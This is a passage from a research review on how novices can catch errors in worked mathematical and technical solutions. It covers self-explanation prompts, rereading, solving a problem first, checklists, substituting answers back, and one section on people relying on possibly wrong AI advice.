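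Gains also varied with the type of prompt. Prompts that had learners define or elaborate a concept produced an average gain of 0.87. Prompts that had them explain their own planning or performance produced an average gain of 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, though only three experiments used them. This is a reason to ask a reader checking line 2 of the equation about the distributive law rather than about how well they are following.

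Average learning gains did not differ significantly between prompts that named specific content (0.51) and general prompts (0.68). In an online experiment with 126 people reading short texts, Bisra found that general prompts led to better short answers than either specific prompts or none. One possible reason is that a general prompt lets readers work on whatever they find unclear.

This does not count against pointed prompts for checking solutions, because a prompt can be pointed without being specific. The question "Which rule turns the line above into this one, and what does it do to each term?" mentions no particular content, so it would suit almost any line of algebra. A reader working alone could use it, but only someone who already suspected line 2 would ask about the 5 in it.

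Two experiments on physics problems suggest that some learners need more help than just being told to explain. In *Effects of Self-Explaining Feedback on Learning from Problem-Solving Errors*, Zhang and Fiorella (2024) gave students feedback on their own errors and had some of them explain what had gone wrong. In the first experiment (131 students), explaining helped them correct errors and solve similar new problems with only one of the feedback designs. In the second (110 students), one group received scaffolded prompts, which offered more explicit support for explaining.

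That group gave better explanations, corrected more errors and did better on similar problems than students with standard prompts or none, though not on less similar problems. Students with standard prompts did not do significantly better than students with none. Because everyone had feedback on their errors, the experiments show how explanation helps people repair mistakes once they have some sign of them, not whether it helps them find mistakes unaided. Große and Renkl's work on explaining incorrect solutions doesn't show this either, because it measured later learning.

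### The few studies closer to detection

Few experiments have measured whether self-explanation helps people find errors they don't yet know about. In one of the closest studies, *Self-Explanation Prompts on Problem-Solving Performance in an Interactive Learning Environment*, Kwon, Kumalasari and Howland trained 47 students to debug web page code. Students who explained the problem cases in their own words did better on a debugging task than students who completed partly written explanations by choosing keywords.

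This result is encouraging because debugging usually involves finding a fault as well as fixing it. However, both groups worked with explanations, so we can't tell how either would have compared with students who only read the code. People debugging a program also usually know that something is wrong with it, so the result is little evidence about whether explainers would accept sound code.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 92 people learning calculus. Some of the later problems gave too little information to solve, and recognising this is a little like recognising that a step is unjustified. Learners who had written their own explanations and received feedback from a language model explained these problems better, by 11.9 percentage points, than learners who had not explained anything. However, they were not reliably better at choosing the right answer, and the groups' overall test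 scores did not differ significantly.

There is stronger evidence that a direct question can help readers use what they know. In *Text validation*, researchers wrote explicit questions from sentences that readers had often failed to recognize as inconsistent with a text. Accuracy for the inconsistent items was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy for the consistent ones. The researchers concluded that readers who missed the inconsistencies had taken in the information needed to notice them.

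Because people answered both kinds of question about equally well, a simple tendency to object can't explain the result. For line 2, the equivalent would be asking "Does 3(x + 5) equal 3x + 5?" instead of "Why does 3(x + 5) equal 3x + 5?" A reader can answer no to the first question, while the second presupposes that the expressions are equal. However, the experiment tested people on texts they had just read, and an algebra novice may still answer the "does" question wrongly.

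### Explaining the error away

People asked to give a reason may give a bad one. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992), people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later recalled them. Many readers missed the contradictions. These readers often remembered only one of the two conflicting statements, or neither, or they gave an explanation that reconciled the two. Some may have thought of the explanation only while trying to recall the paragraph, but it still made the text seem to make sense.

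Otero and Kintsch simulated the results with a model of reading comprehension in which readers give more weight to statements that seem important. Readers who missed contradictions gave those statements too much weight. They kept their overall interpretation of the text, or their prior beliefs, and discounted statements that did not fit. A reader of the equation could do the same. Multiplying out the brackets, moving the 5 and dividing by 3 is a sensible plan, and a reader who understands it may accept an incorrect line because that step belongs at that point in the plan.

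The readers in that study explained contradictions away without being prompted. In *Hidden conflicts*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked people to explain inconsistencies and measured detection directly. In five studies, people found inconsistencies harder to detect after they had explained one. Control conditions showed that people could detect comparable inconsistencies they had not explained, and one study found the effect when the same participants did all the tasks.

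The explanations changed how people understood the general statements. Suppose someone reads that every train to the coast stops at the junction, but that today's train did not. If they explain the conflict by saying that engineers had closed the station, they now take "every train" to mean "every train, normally", and the two claims no longer conflict. Speakers often mean this in everyday conversation, but in algebra a rule that holds only normally can't justify a step. A reader who decides that the 3 "belongs to the x here" has explained line 2 and missed the error.

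According to *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of work by Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and others, people are less likely to judge statements inconsistent when an explanation is available, whether or not it is true. A plausible comment printed beside a false step could therefore make the step harder to question, even if readers don't produce the explanation themselves.

The finding is about short sets of statements, so it doesn't show that self-explanation always makes readers worse at checking mathematics. Exceptions to a rule such as a(b + c) = ab + ac are much harder to explain away than exceptions to a generalisation about trains. But Hodds and colleagues cite earlier research showing that learners' self-explanations are often wrong or inadequate, and their own training did not significantly reduce the number of false ones.

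The good results for learning and the bad results for detection may have the same cause. Bisra describes an experiment in which about two-thirds of students who explained a text on the circulatory system to themselves replaced a flawed understanding with the correct one. Bringing their ideas into line with the text was an improvement because the text was right. When the text is wrong, the same effort can lead a reader to give up a correct idea.

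### Asking how the step could be wrong

A prompt that does not assume the step is correct might reduce this risk. In *Hidden conflicts*, people who explained the events became worse at detecting inconsistencies, but people who judged which event was more surprising did not. The harm evidently came from looking for an explanation that made both conflicting statements true, not from thinking about them. A reader may therefore do better to evaluate a step before trying to make sense of it.

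One option is to ask "Why could this step be wrong?" The closest tested method is corrective self-explanation, in which students explain how and why a solution is incorrect. LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation* cites a 2002 study by Siegler in which students learned more about mathematical equality when they explained incorrect answers as well as correct ones. But the incorrect answers were already identified as such, and the study measured learning, so it can't show whether the question would help a reader who doesn't know if a solution is correct.

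Asking only how a step could be wrong may also make readers too suspicious. Baker and Anderson's students rejected most of the sound paragraphs when they had to find and explain inconsistencies. A safer wording might be "What would make this step fail, and has that happened here?" Line 2 would fail if the author had not multiplied the 5 by 3, which is what happened. Line 3 would fail if the author had subtracted 5 from only one side, but the author subtracted it from both, so the reader can accept the step.

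This wording still relies on the reader knowing how such steps go wrong, and no study has tested it directly. To do so, researchers would need to give novices a mix of correct and flawed solutions, asking one group why each step follows, asking another what would make it fail, and having a third simply read. They would need to count correct steps wrongly flagged as well as errors caught, since asking about failure could easily increase both.

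## Does reading again, or solving the problem first, reveal more errors?

A reader who doesn't suspect a particular step can still reread the solution, or put it aside and try the problem. Rereading gives them another chance to understand each line and draw inferences they missed. If they try the problem, they can compare the solution with their own attempt.

Rereading alone has worked poorly so far, both for Baker's students and for the Shanghai student who went over the minimum problem twice. The most encouraging result for a second look comes from a small interview study, but its students did much more than reread.

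### A second look at four proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each judged four arguments for the same theorem: if the square of a positive integer n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test. One was a valid proof, and the others failed in different ways:

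- The muddled argument treats odd and even squares separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and uses n for two different numbers in one equation.
- The argument with a gap writes n² = 3x, rewrites this as n × n = 3x, and announces that 3 divides n. That last step is the whole theorem.
- The converse argument assumes in its second line that n = 3m and shows that n² is then a multiple of 3. This proves that multiples of 3 have squares that are multiples of 3, which is the theorem back to front.

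The students first read the four arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and then reread them all together. Selden and Selden recorded the students' verdicts at the start and end of each reading.

| Verdict | First reading, start | First reading, end | Second reading, start | Second reading, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument rejected (of 24) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Flawed argument accepted | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
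| Unsure about a flawed argument | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Valid proof accepted (of 8) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Valid proof rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure about the valid proof | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Correct verdicts rose from 15 of 32, just under half, to 26 of 32, or 81%. The hit rate went from 42% to 75%, and by the end nobody rejected the valid proof. Greater suspicion would not produce that pattern, because it would have turned some of the students against the valid proof too. (Eight verdicts on a single valid proof are a thin basis for a false-alarm rate, though.)

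Part of the rise came from a rule of the interview. Students could answer "unsure" until the end of the second reading, when the interviewer insisted on a decision. If they had simply guessed on the nine verdicts that were "unsure" at the start, four or five would have been right, for a total of 19 or 20. They reached 26, so they did better than guessing, but they mostly settled doubts rather than corrected mistakes. Wrong acceptances fell only from eight to six. They dropped from four to one for the converse argument, stayed at three for the muddled argument, and rose from one to two for the argument with a gap.

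It is hard to tell how much rereading contributed to this, because there was no control group. The interviewer taught the students' course and ran the sessions partly as lessons. The interviewer never told them whether an argument was a proof, but did answer general questions and ask for reasons. A student known as KC first called the converse argument a proof because it looked like the muddled one. The interviewer was surprised by the comparison, questioned her about it, and later asked whether what she had was good enough for a proof. KC thought silently for 30 seconds and changed her mind. The interviewer's surprise may have given her a hint that a student reading alone would not get.

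The help could also backfire. Another student, JB, objected to the equation n² = 9n² in the muddled argument because it made no sense to him. The interviewer suggested that the author might have meant n² = 9m². JB agreed and eventually accepted the argument with its variables renamed. He had noticed a real error, but the interviewer's charitable reading removed his reason for doubting the rest of the argument.

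The largest single increase in correct verdicts, from 18 to 23, came between the end of the first reading and the start of the second. By then the students had seen all four arguments, so practice and comparison may have helped as much as the questioning. Selden and Selden credit further reflection and the exchanges with the interviewer. To measure the effect of rereading alone, a study would need a second group with the same four arguments and the same amount of time, but no interviewer.

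### Solving before reading

One of the high-ability students interviewed by Luo and colleagues skipped the printed solution to the minimum problem and worked out the answer for himself. He used Cauchy's inequality, which gives

(x + y)(1/x + 2/y) ≥ (1 + √2)²

Since x + y = 1, the left side is the expression in the problem, so its minimum is (1 + √2)², or 3 + 2√2. The printed answer was 4√2, so he knew the solution was wrong before he looked for the error. When he went back to the text, he soon saw that the two equality conditions did not match. The average student who had felt that something was strange never found this mismatch, because everything he checked came from the solution itself.

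Luo and colleagues found that this difference was more widespread. When the able students did not spot the error on a first reading, they usually wrote their own solution and compared the two. The average students mostly reread and were easily led by the text, and they missed many of the errors that every able student found.

Ability and strategy went together, so the gap between the groups can't show that the strategy helped students find more errors. Six of the eight able students had won prizes in a national mathematics competition, and they would probably have found more errors by any method. The able students were also used to working this way. All eight said they tried to solve problems by more than one method, which only one average student did even occasionally. Nobody asked the average students to solve the problems first, and it isn't clear that many could have. Four of them tried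 to write a correct solution to the minimum problem after working through the flawed solution, and two succeeded.

One average student, who had found none of the three errors, said that students should solve a problem or see it solved correctly before they see a wrong solution, because first impressions are hard to change.

Selden and Selden's students all tried to prove the theorem first, as a warm-up set by the interviewer, and two succeeded. Only those two correctly said that the converse argument had proved the converse. Several others eventually rejected the argument but couldn't say what it did prove. This would fit the idea that constructing a proof shows a reader how a proof of that theorem has to begin and end, but the two may also have been the strongest students in the class.

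The same warm-up is also a reason not to expect too much from solving the problem first. Everyone had attempted the theorem before giving a first verdict, and those first verdicts were right less than half the time. The attempt evidently did not make the flaws obvious to the six who failed.

It even misled BH, one of the two who succeeded. She had made a false start on her own proof before finding a correct one. When she read the muddled argument, she thought its author was assuming the conclusion and said they were "doing it the way I wanted to". Selden and Selden believe that she was seeing her own misstep in an argument that did not contain it. Her mistake did no harm because the argument was wrong, but with a sound solution she would have reported an error that wasn't there.

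### Choosing among rival solutions

A reader who can't solve the problem can compare several solutions by other people. For the physics teaching dissertation *Selecting the Correct Solution to a Physics Problem When Given Several Possibilities*, Richards (2010) gave 15 undergraduates and six graduate students four mechanics problems, each with three solutions. The students knew that exactly one solution to each problem was correct, and they thought aloud while choosing it and looking for the errors in the others.

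This design keeps general suspicion from affecting the result, because a reader who distrusts all three solutions still has to pick one. It also lets readers compare solutions, and participants tended to discuss whatever differed between them, such as the physical principle or the choice of initial and final states. Disagreement between solutions therefore seems to direct attention to steps that a reader might otherwise overlook, although Richards had no group that read only one solution and so could not measure this effect.

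Participants sometimes looked at the right step and still misjudged it. One problem concerned two pucks pulled by threads. One thread pulled on the centre of its puck, and the other was wound around its puck, which spun as the thread unwound. The pucks moved the same distance in the same time, and the question was which thread pulled harder. The forces are equal, because the motion of a puck's centre depends only on the total force, not on whether the puck spins. Two of the three solutions wrongly brought rotation into the calculation. Many participants noticed that the correct solution left rotation out and rejected it for that reason. One said, "solution number three didn't include rotation."

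In that case, comparison with two longer-seeming analyses made a sound solution look incomplete. It might have looked more complete on its own. Something similar happened with a problem about throwing clay or a rubber ball at a door to shut it. More than half of the participants chose an energy argument, though the correct solution used angular momentum. One participant ruled out the correct solution because he remembered doing the problem before his course had reached angular momentum.

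On the puck problem, four of the 15 undergraduates judged solutions against their existing beliefs about the forces. One expected equal forces and so moved towards the correct solution, while another expected the second puck to need less force and favoured a wrong one. This check is quick, but its reliability depends on how well the reader understands the physics.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

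Research on AI advice has tested a less demanding kind of attempt, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Designers call this a "cognitive forcing function", a way of making people think when they decide. These experiments mostly measure the final decision rather than whether anyone found an error, and few use worked solutions.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for three quarters of the meals. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. There were also three forcing conditions. In one, people had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third,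 they had to click to see it.

On meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for people in the forcing conditions and 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Across all meals, people in the forcing conditions did about as well as those who saw the suggestion immediately (57% and 56%), and both groups did better than people working alone (42%).

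The forcing conditions probably made people a little better at telling wrong AI suggestions from correct ones. People followed a wrong suggestion 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% under forcing. The overall averages imply that they followed a correct one about 72% and 67% of the time, respectively. If we treat not following the AI as an objection, the hit rate rose by 16 points and the false-alarm rate by about 5, and d′ rose from a very low value of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

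Committing to an answer first may not have caused this result, since the three forcing conditions did not differ significantly. People who chose first made that choice in the same position as people with no AI, who were right on 49% of these meals. If they finished near the 27% average for forcing, a fair number must have found the right ingredient and then given it up when the AI disagreed.

In other settings people cling to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and classifying reviews. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they kept their answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong and 66% of cases where it was right. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling bad advice from good (d′ of about 0.4), and most of their resistance to wrong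 answers came from a general reluctance to change their minds when contradicted.

In the same figures, the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases. By a rough calculation, it was wrong in 38% of the cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's and 15% of those where the two agreed. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to look again, although the AI was still more likely to be right than the person.

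Berger and colleagues propose having a second person settle disagreements by judging the case without seeing the AI's answer. This was more accurate than letting one person weigh the advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the second judge sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right. But it was worse at catching the AI's errors. The second judge rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, since people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Overall, the method was more accurate than plain AI advice in all ten datasets. It was less accurate than advice only in three comparisons where the AI also explained its judgment. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51.1% of the time without help, so an independent opinion was close to a guess and added little.

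Other tests of forcing have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is closer to error detection, because participants had to say whether an AI's plan and draft contained errors, and some contained none. Only one of its designs, Assumptions, improved accuracy, and the advantage was not uniform after accounting for differences between participants.

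Committing to an answer first also doesn't always keep people independent. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists brought their existing hypotheses to an AI agent, while a group of six doctors worked alongside it throughout. The specialists converged on the agent's diagnoses more than the group of six did. Both groups were tiny, and only the group of six included trainees.

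People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a full explanation than when they saw a partial one meant to make them think through the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports this result from two studies in which people received a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none. One study asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network, and the other asked 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations still worked better than none. This is a reason for novices who attempt a problem first to read the steps of the worked solution afterwards, rather than rely on their attempt alone.

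### Failed attempts and shared mistakes

An attempt can be useful even if the reader never reaches an answer, because it shows where the difficulty lies. Anyone who tries to prove Selden and Selden's theorem directly will write n² = 3x and then get stuck, since the equation doesn't show how the factor of 3 is divided between the two n's. The argument with a gap skips this step, and a reader who has just been stuck there has a reason to stop and check how it is justified.

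KC did something close to this while reading. She tried to fill in the missing step on paper and could not. She first thought that she might not understand the concept, then concluded that the argument was probably not a proof. A novice who gets stuck can't easily tell whether the author skipped something or knows something the novice doesn't, so a failed attempt is more useful for flagging a possible error than for confirming one. No experiment has measured how often failed attempts lead novices to the error.

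A completed attempt can help more, because the reader can compare the two solutions and look for the first line where they differ. Someone who solves 3(x + 5) = 27 correctly will have 3x + 15 = 27 where the flawed solution has 3x + 5 = 27, and then only has to decide which of the two lines is right. This works best if both solutions use the same method. The student who used Cauchy's inequality had no matching line to compare, and had to find the error by examining the flawed solution itself.

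None of this helps if the reader makes the same mistake as the author. A reader who believes that the 3 multiplies only the x will also get 22/3, and will take the match as confirmation. Many students would likewise solve the minimum problem using the same two inequalities that the flawed solution combines. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that even psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgments.

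How far a novice can trust an answer that matches the worked solution depends on how often they make the same mistake as its author. Suppose that 10 of 100 solutions are flawed, and that a novice correctly solves 40% of the problems that have sound solutions. If the novice never repeats the author's mistake, the two answers will agree 36 times, and all 36 solutions will be sound. The answers will disagree 64 times, and 10 of those solutions (16%) will be flawed. Now suppose that the novice makes the same mistake as the author in five of the ten flawed cases. The answers will agree 41 times, and five of those solutions (12%) will be flawed, which is slightly higher than the 10% chance of a flaw before the novice tried the problem.

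## Do checklists help readers who lack expertise?

Readers who try a problem for themselves can repeat the author's mistake, because nothing in the attempt makes them think of it. A checklist of questions about the solution might help, because it can bring up kinds of error they would not have considered. It can also keep them checking after a first pass has satisfied them. In medicine, accepting a working diagnosis too early is called premature closure, and *The influence of prompts on final year medical students' learning process* (Berndt, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the main source of error when doctors interpret their findings.

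A checklist does not help much if the reader lacks the knowledge to answer its questions. Most experiments on this use program code, where researchers can plant errors and count how many people find them.

### Naming the kind of error

The simplest checklist names only the kind of error to look for. Baker (1989), in *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader*, describes more fully the experiment in which students read that Ronald Reagan was governor of Montana. The passages contained made-up words, false facts and contradictions. Half the students knew to expect these three kinds of problem and saw an example of each, while the rest knew only that there were problems. By this account, even the group that noticed the Montana error just 24% of the time had received a general warning, so the rise to 51% would come from naming the kind of error.

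Naming the kinds of problems made students more likely to check for false facts and contradictions. It did not change how often they checked for made-up words, which they were already looking for. A checklist item probably adds most when it covers something the reader would otherwise ignore. But naming the problems did not make up for weaker reading skills. The students who found the most problems had strong verbal skills and also knew what to expect.

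In a later experiment, Baker planted seven kinds of problem in passages from grade-school textbooks. Adults found between 54% and 79% of them, depending on the kind, and again did better when they knew the kinds in advance. Nearly all of them (97%) used at least five of the seven standards at some point. They knew what to check for but did not check consistently, which is where a list could help. (Baker's summary gives no false-alarm rates for either experiment, so part of the gain may be greater suspicion.)

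People who look for one kind of error can also miss another. Baker describes a 1981 experiment by Tikhomirov and Klochko in which 45 people, from high-school students to physics lecturers, checked the grammar of a story. The story contained physical impossibilities, such as rivers flowing up mountains, but only one person mentioned any. When the researchers later asked those who had missed the impossibilities to look for them, the detection rate rose to 84%. A person working through a list of arithmetic checks may likewise fail to notice that a solution answers the wrong question.

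### General and specific items

A general checklist item such as "Is each step justified?" covers every faulty step, including the earlier one from 3(x + 5) = 27 to 3x + 5 = 27. But readers must know what would justify a step to answer correctly, and a novice who has the distributive rule wrong will answer yes for this one.

The question "Was every term inside the bracket multiplied?" is much easier to answer. The reader sees that the 5 is still 5 and answers no. The question also provides a little of the missing knowledge, since it implies that every term should be multiplied. But it doesn't help with the minimum problem, which has no bracket to expand. That solution would need an item such as "Do the values that make each inequality an equality agree?", which would have to be written by someone who knew enough about inequalities to include it.

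General checklist items cover more errors than specific ones but require more expertise. Adding specific items makes the list longer, and people may stop reading it. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, repeat the usual advice to software inspectors to keep the list to one page (about 25 items), word each question precisely, and give hints on how to answer it. They also point out that lists rarely explain whether to go through the whole document once for each question or read it first and answer the questions afterwards. Because people write checklists from past errors, a list can miss a whole class of new errors.

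### Experienced programmers and security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest test of what a checklist adds to a warning. In the study, 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering website users. Most were not novices, as 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code had two security flaws. It wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break.

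One group had no special instructions. Another was asked to look for security flaws and given a definition of a security flaw. Two more groups got the same instructions as the second group plus a checklist: one got a general security checklist of 22 items, and the other got a tailored checklist of seven items, all of which applied to this code. Both checklists included an item for each flaw.

| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
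|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

People asked to look for security flaws found 54% of them, compared with 12% for people who weren't asked. Braz and colleagues report this as an eightfold increase in the odds of finding a flaw. Neither checklist produced a significant further gain. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tailored list, but there was no sign of one for the log file.

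Participants' comments help explain why. One had not noticed which scrambling method the code used until the checklist prompted another look, and then remembered that the method, MD5, was weak. Another read the same checklist but did not know this, and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation among people who had a checklist and still missed the weak method.

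For the log file, people more often blamed inattention or a focus on something other than security. A checklist should help with that, and eight people said it made them recheck the code. But some had found the flaw before reaching the item, and a few read the list only after finishing the review or ignored it. The software warned people about unanswered items but could not make them recheck the code before answering.

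Braz and colleagues do not report how often participants objected to harmless code, so some of the gain may come from participants being more suspicious of code in general, although they did have to identify the particular flaws. Even experienced programmers with a list tailored to the code in front of them missed more than half of the log-file flaws and about a third of the weak-method flaws, which is discouraging for novices.

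### Students reviewing code

Students might need a checklist more than professionals do. *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists* (Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2021) cites earlier studies in which checklists helped inexperienced students learn to review code by directing them to important issues. In the paper's own study, 394 students wrote 1,791 checklist questions. According to Braz and colleagues, it found that students could anticipate likely defects and write fairly good checklists. This does not show that they would catch those defects in someone else's program.

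Akinola and Osofisan measured error detection directly by giving 20 final-year computer science students a 156-line program for calculations with matrices (grids of numbers), with 18 planted errors. The students had some training but had never inspected code before. Half had a checklist on the screen. They reported no significant difference between the two groups in errors found, time spent or false objections.

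However, its statistical tests compared the averages of four artificial teams on each side, and the paper also prints the individual scores. These look worse for the checklist:

| Average per student | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (of 18) | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| False objections | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Time | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |

A t-test on the number of errors each student found gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With only ten students in each group, the groups may still have differed in ability. The checklist may also have backfired by encouraging students to stop when they reached the end of it.

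Other studies with students had mixed results. Braz and colleagues mention an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and made half as many false objections, which would mean the checklist helped them tell real problems from false ones. Two experiments on documents that specify what a program should do found no difference in the number of defects detected. When Jenkins and Ademoye (2011) had students proofread their own code with a checklist before handing it in, the results were inconclusive.

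Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. In a study described in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Wurzel Gonçalves gave 70 people simple and complex code to review. Some had a plain checklist, some had a guided one that set out what to check, where and when, and some had neither. With the guided list, inexperienced reviewers found more errors in the simple code. The plain list worked better for complex code, which Wurzel Gonçalves attributes to reviewers being free to find their own way around. Participants found few errors overall, so these differences are tentative. They suggest that a novice could follow a fixed order of checks for a short calculation but might need to move back and forth in a longer argument.

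### Medical students reading heart traces

Doctors often misread electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Berndt and colleagues tested whether prompts would reduce such errors among 100 final-year medical students. These students had much more relevant knowledge than novices but lacked a specialist's experience.

All the students worked through four cases on a computer, using a seven-point scheme they already knew for reading ECGs. The control group did only this. Other students also had to justify their answers, analyse their own errors, or do both. To analyse an error, they described it, classified it as a problem of knowledge, data collection, interpretation or verification, and named a strategy for avoiding it in future.

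The four groups did not differ significantly on a later test with nine new cases, so general questions about one's reasoning added nothing measurable to the seven-point scheme. Because every group used the scheme, the experiment can't show whether the scheme helped. The test also measured how well students read ECGs themselves, not whether they could find errors in another person's reading. Berndt and colleagues note from earlier research that prompts tend to fail when they are worded abstractly and give learners no concrete way to improve. "Which kind of error was this?" may be such a prompt, since students can classify an error as faulty interpretation without knowing the right interpretation.

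Students who had to justify their answers also reported lower motivation, which matters for a check that people would use voluntarily.

### What is not an error

Every question on a checklist is another chance to object to a sound solution. Suppose a novice wrongly finds fault on 5% of the items when the solution is sound, and rejects the solution after a single fault. If the mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate for a list of k items is

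1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a reader wrongly answers "no" to each checklist question 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a correct solution is 19% for four questions, 30% for seven and 68% for 22. The mistakes may overlap, which would lower these figures, but a long list can still lead readers to reject correct work even if each question seems reliable. One remedy is for readers to recheck the solution after a "no" before rejecting it.

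Another approach is to teach people which oddities are harmless. *Something's different* (Mason, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did this with students learning to inspect a virtual LEGO model of a cargo bag for dropping supplies from an aircraft. In the first experiment, 85 students watched videos of ten errors, such as a missing grab handle or twisted cables, and four harmless differences, such as a battery box in another colour. Everyone learned that the differences were not errors, and half also heard why each error was dangerous and each difference was not. For example, the colour of the battery box depended only on the manufacturer.

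The students then judged 24 photographs, of which ten showed errors, ten a correct bag and four harmless differences. Both groups caught nearly all the errors. But students who had not heard the reasons wrongly flagged the harmless differences more than half the time, even though they had learned that these were not errors. Students who had heard the reasons made significantly fewer of these false alarms. Since both groups caught errors at similar rates, the reasons seem to have helped students tell errors from harmless differences, and not just made them more reluctant to object.

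A second experiment with 98 students gave the same result on a different bag. The students then learned another bag without any reasons, and those who had heard reasons for the earlier bag still made fewer false alarms, though by a smaller margin. The harmless differences on the two bags were very similar, so this tested transfer only between similar tasks. The explanations of harmless differences also ended with "This is not an error", so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reminder.

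These students were novices at the task, but they had seen every error beforehand and only needed to recognise it. Finding an unfamiliar error in a calculation is much harder. The treatment of false alarms may still carry over to calculations. A novice can easily mistake an unusual method or a skipped routine step for an error, as the physics students did when they rejected the correct puck solution for leaving out rotation. A checklist could include reminders that solving an equation in a different order is fine as long as each line still follows, or that 22/3 and 7⅓ are the same number.

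### A checklist for a step-by-step answer

A short list for a quantitative answer might have four items:

- **The question:** What does the final number measure, and is that what the problem asked for?
- **The given numbers:** Does each number taken from the problem match the original?
- **The steps:** What does each new number stand for, and which rule or fact produces it from the lines above?
- **The units:** Do the units agree within each line, and is the answer in the units requested?

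Take a tank that holds 5,400 litres and is one-third full. A pump adds 12 litres a minute, and the problem asks how many hours it will take to fill the tank. Here is a flawed solution:

1. 5,400 ÷ 3 = 1,800 litres
2. 1,800 ÷ 12 = 150 minutes
3. 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours

The solution's numbers match the problem, its arithmetic and units are correct, and it gives a time in hours, as requested. If the third item only asked whether each step was justified, a hurried reader could tick all four. But asking what 1,800 stands for shows that it is the water already in the tank. The pump has to add the other 3,600 litres, which takes 300 minutes, or five hours.

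None of the experiments above tested these items one at a time, so the evidence for them is indirect. The case for helping novices is strongest for checking the given numbers. A miscopied number makes the solution contradict the problem, and Baker's students were more likely to look for contradictions when they knew to expect them. Comparing two numbers also takes no mathematical training.

The closest evidence for checking whether a solution answers the question comes from Selden and Selden, where half of the students initially accepted an argument that proved the converse of the statement instead of the statement itself. This shows that readers can miss such errors, but not that a checklist would help catch them. Checking units is logical because quantities in different units can't be equal without a conversion, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps novices catch errors.

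The checklist item about steps covers the most errors and depends most on expertise. Undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's study in effect answered a general version of it when they judged whether proofs were valid, and they did no better than chance. In a word problem, the item is easier when readers are asked what each number stands for, because they can answer from the situation described.

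## When does substituting values back expose a wrong answer?

Checking the steps of a solution, with or without a checklist, requires knowing what makes a step valid. With a substitution check, the reader can skip the steps and put the answer back into the original problem to see whether it satisfies the conditions.

Substituting back exposes the wrong answer in the solution that gets x = 22/3 from 3(x + 5) = 27. The left side becomes 3(22/3 + 5) = 3(37/3) = 37, not 27. A reader can find this out without knowing the distributive rule that the solution breaks.

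A lesson on AccessIM, a school mathematics curriculum site, explains why substituting back works. Each valid step in solving an equation gives a new equation with the same solution, so the correct final value must also satisfy the original equation.

Substituting the answer into each line can also locate the error. The value 22/3 fails in line 1 but works in line 2, 3x + 5 = 27, because 22 + 5 is 27, so the error must be in the step between them. Even a reader who can't explain the error then knows which step to ask about.

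Substitution can also catch a wrong answer when every step looks legitimate. To solve √(x + 2) = x, most people would square both sides and get x + 2 = x², which has the solutions 2 and −1. Squaring is allowed, but it can introduce extra solutions. Substituting −1 into the original equation gives √1 = −1, which is false because √1 is 1.

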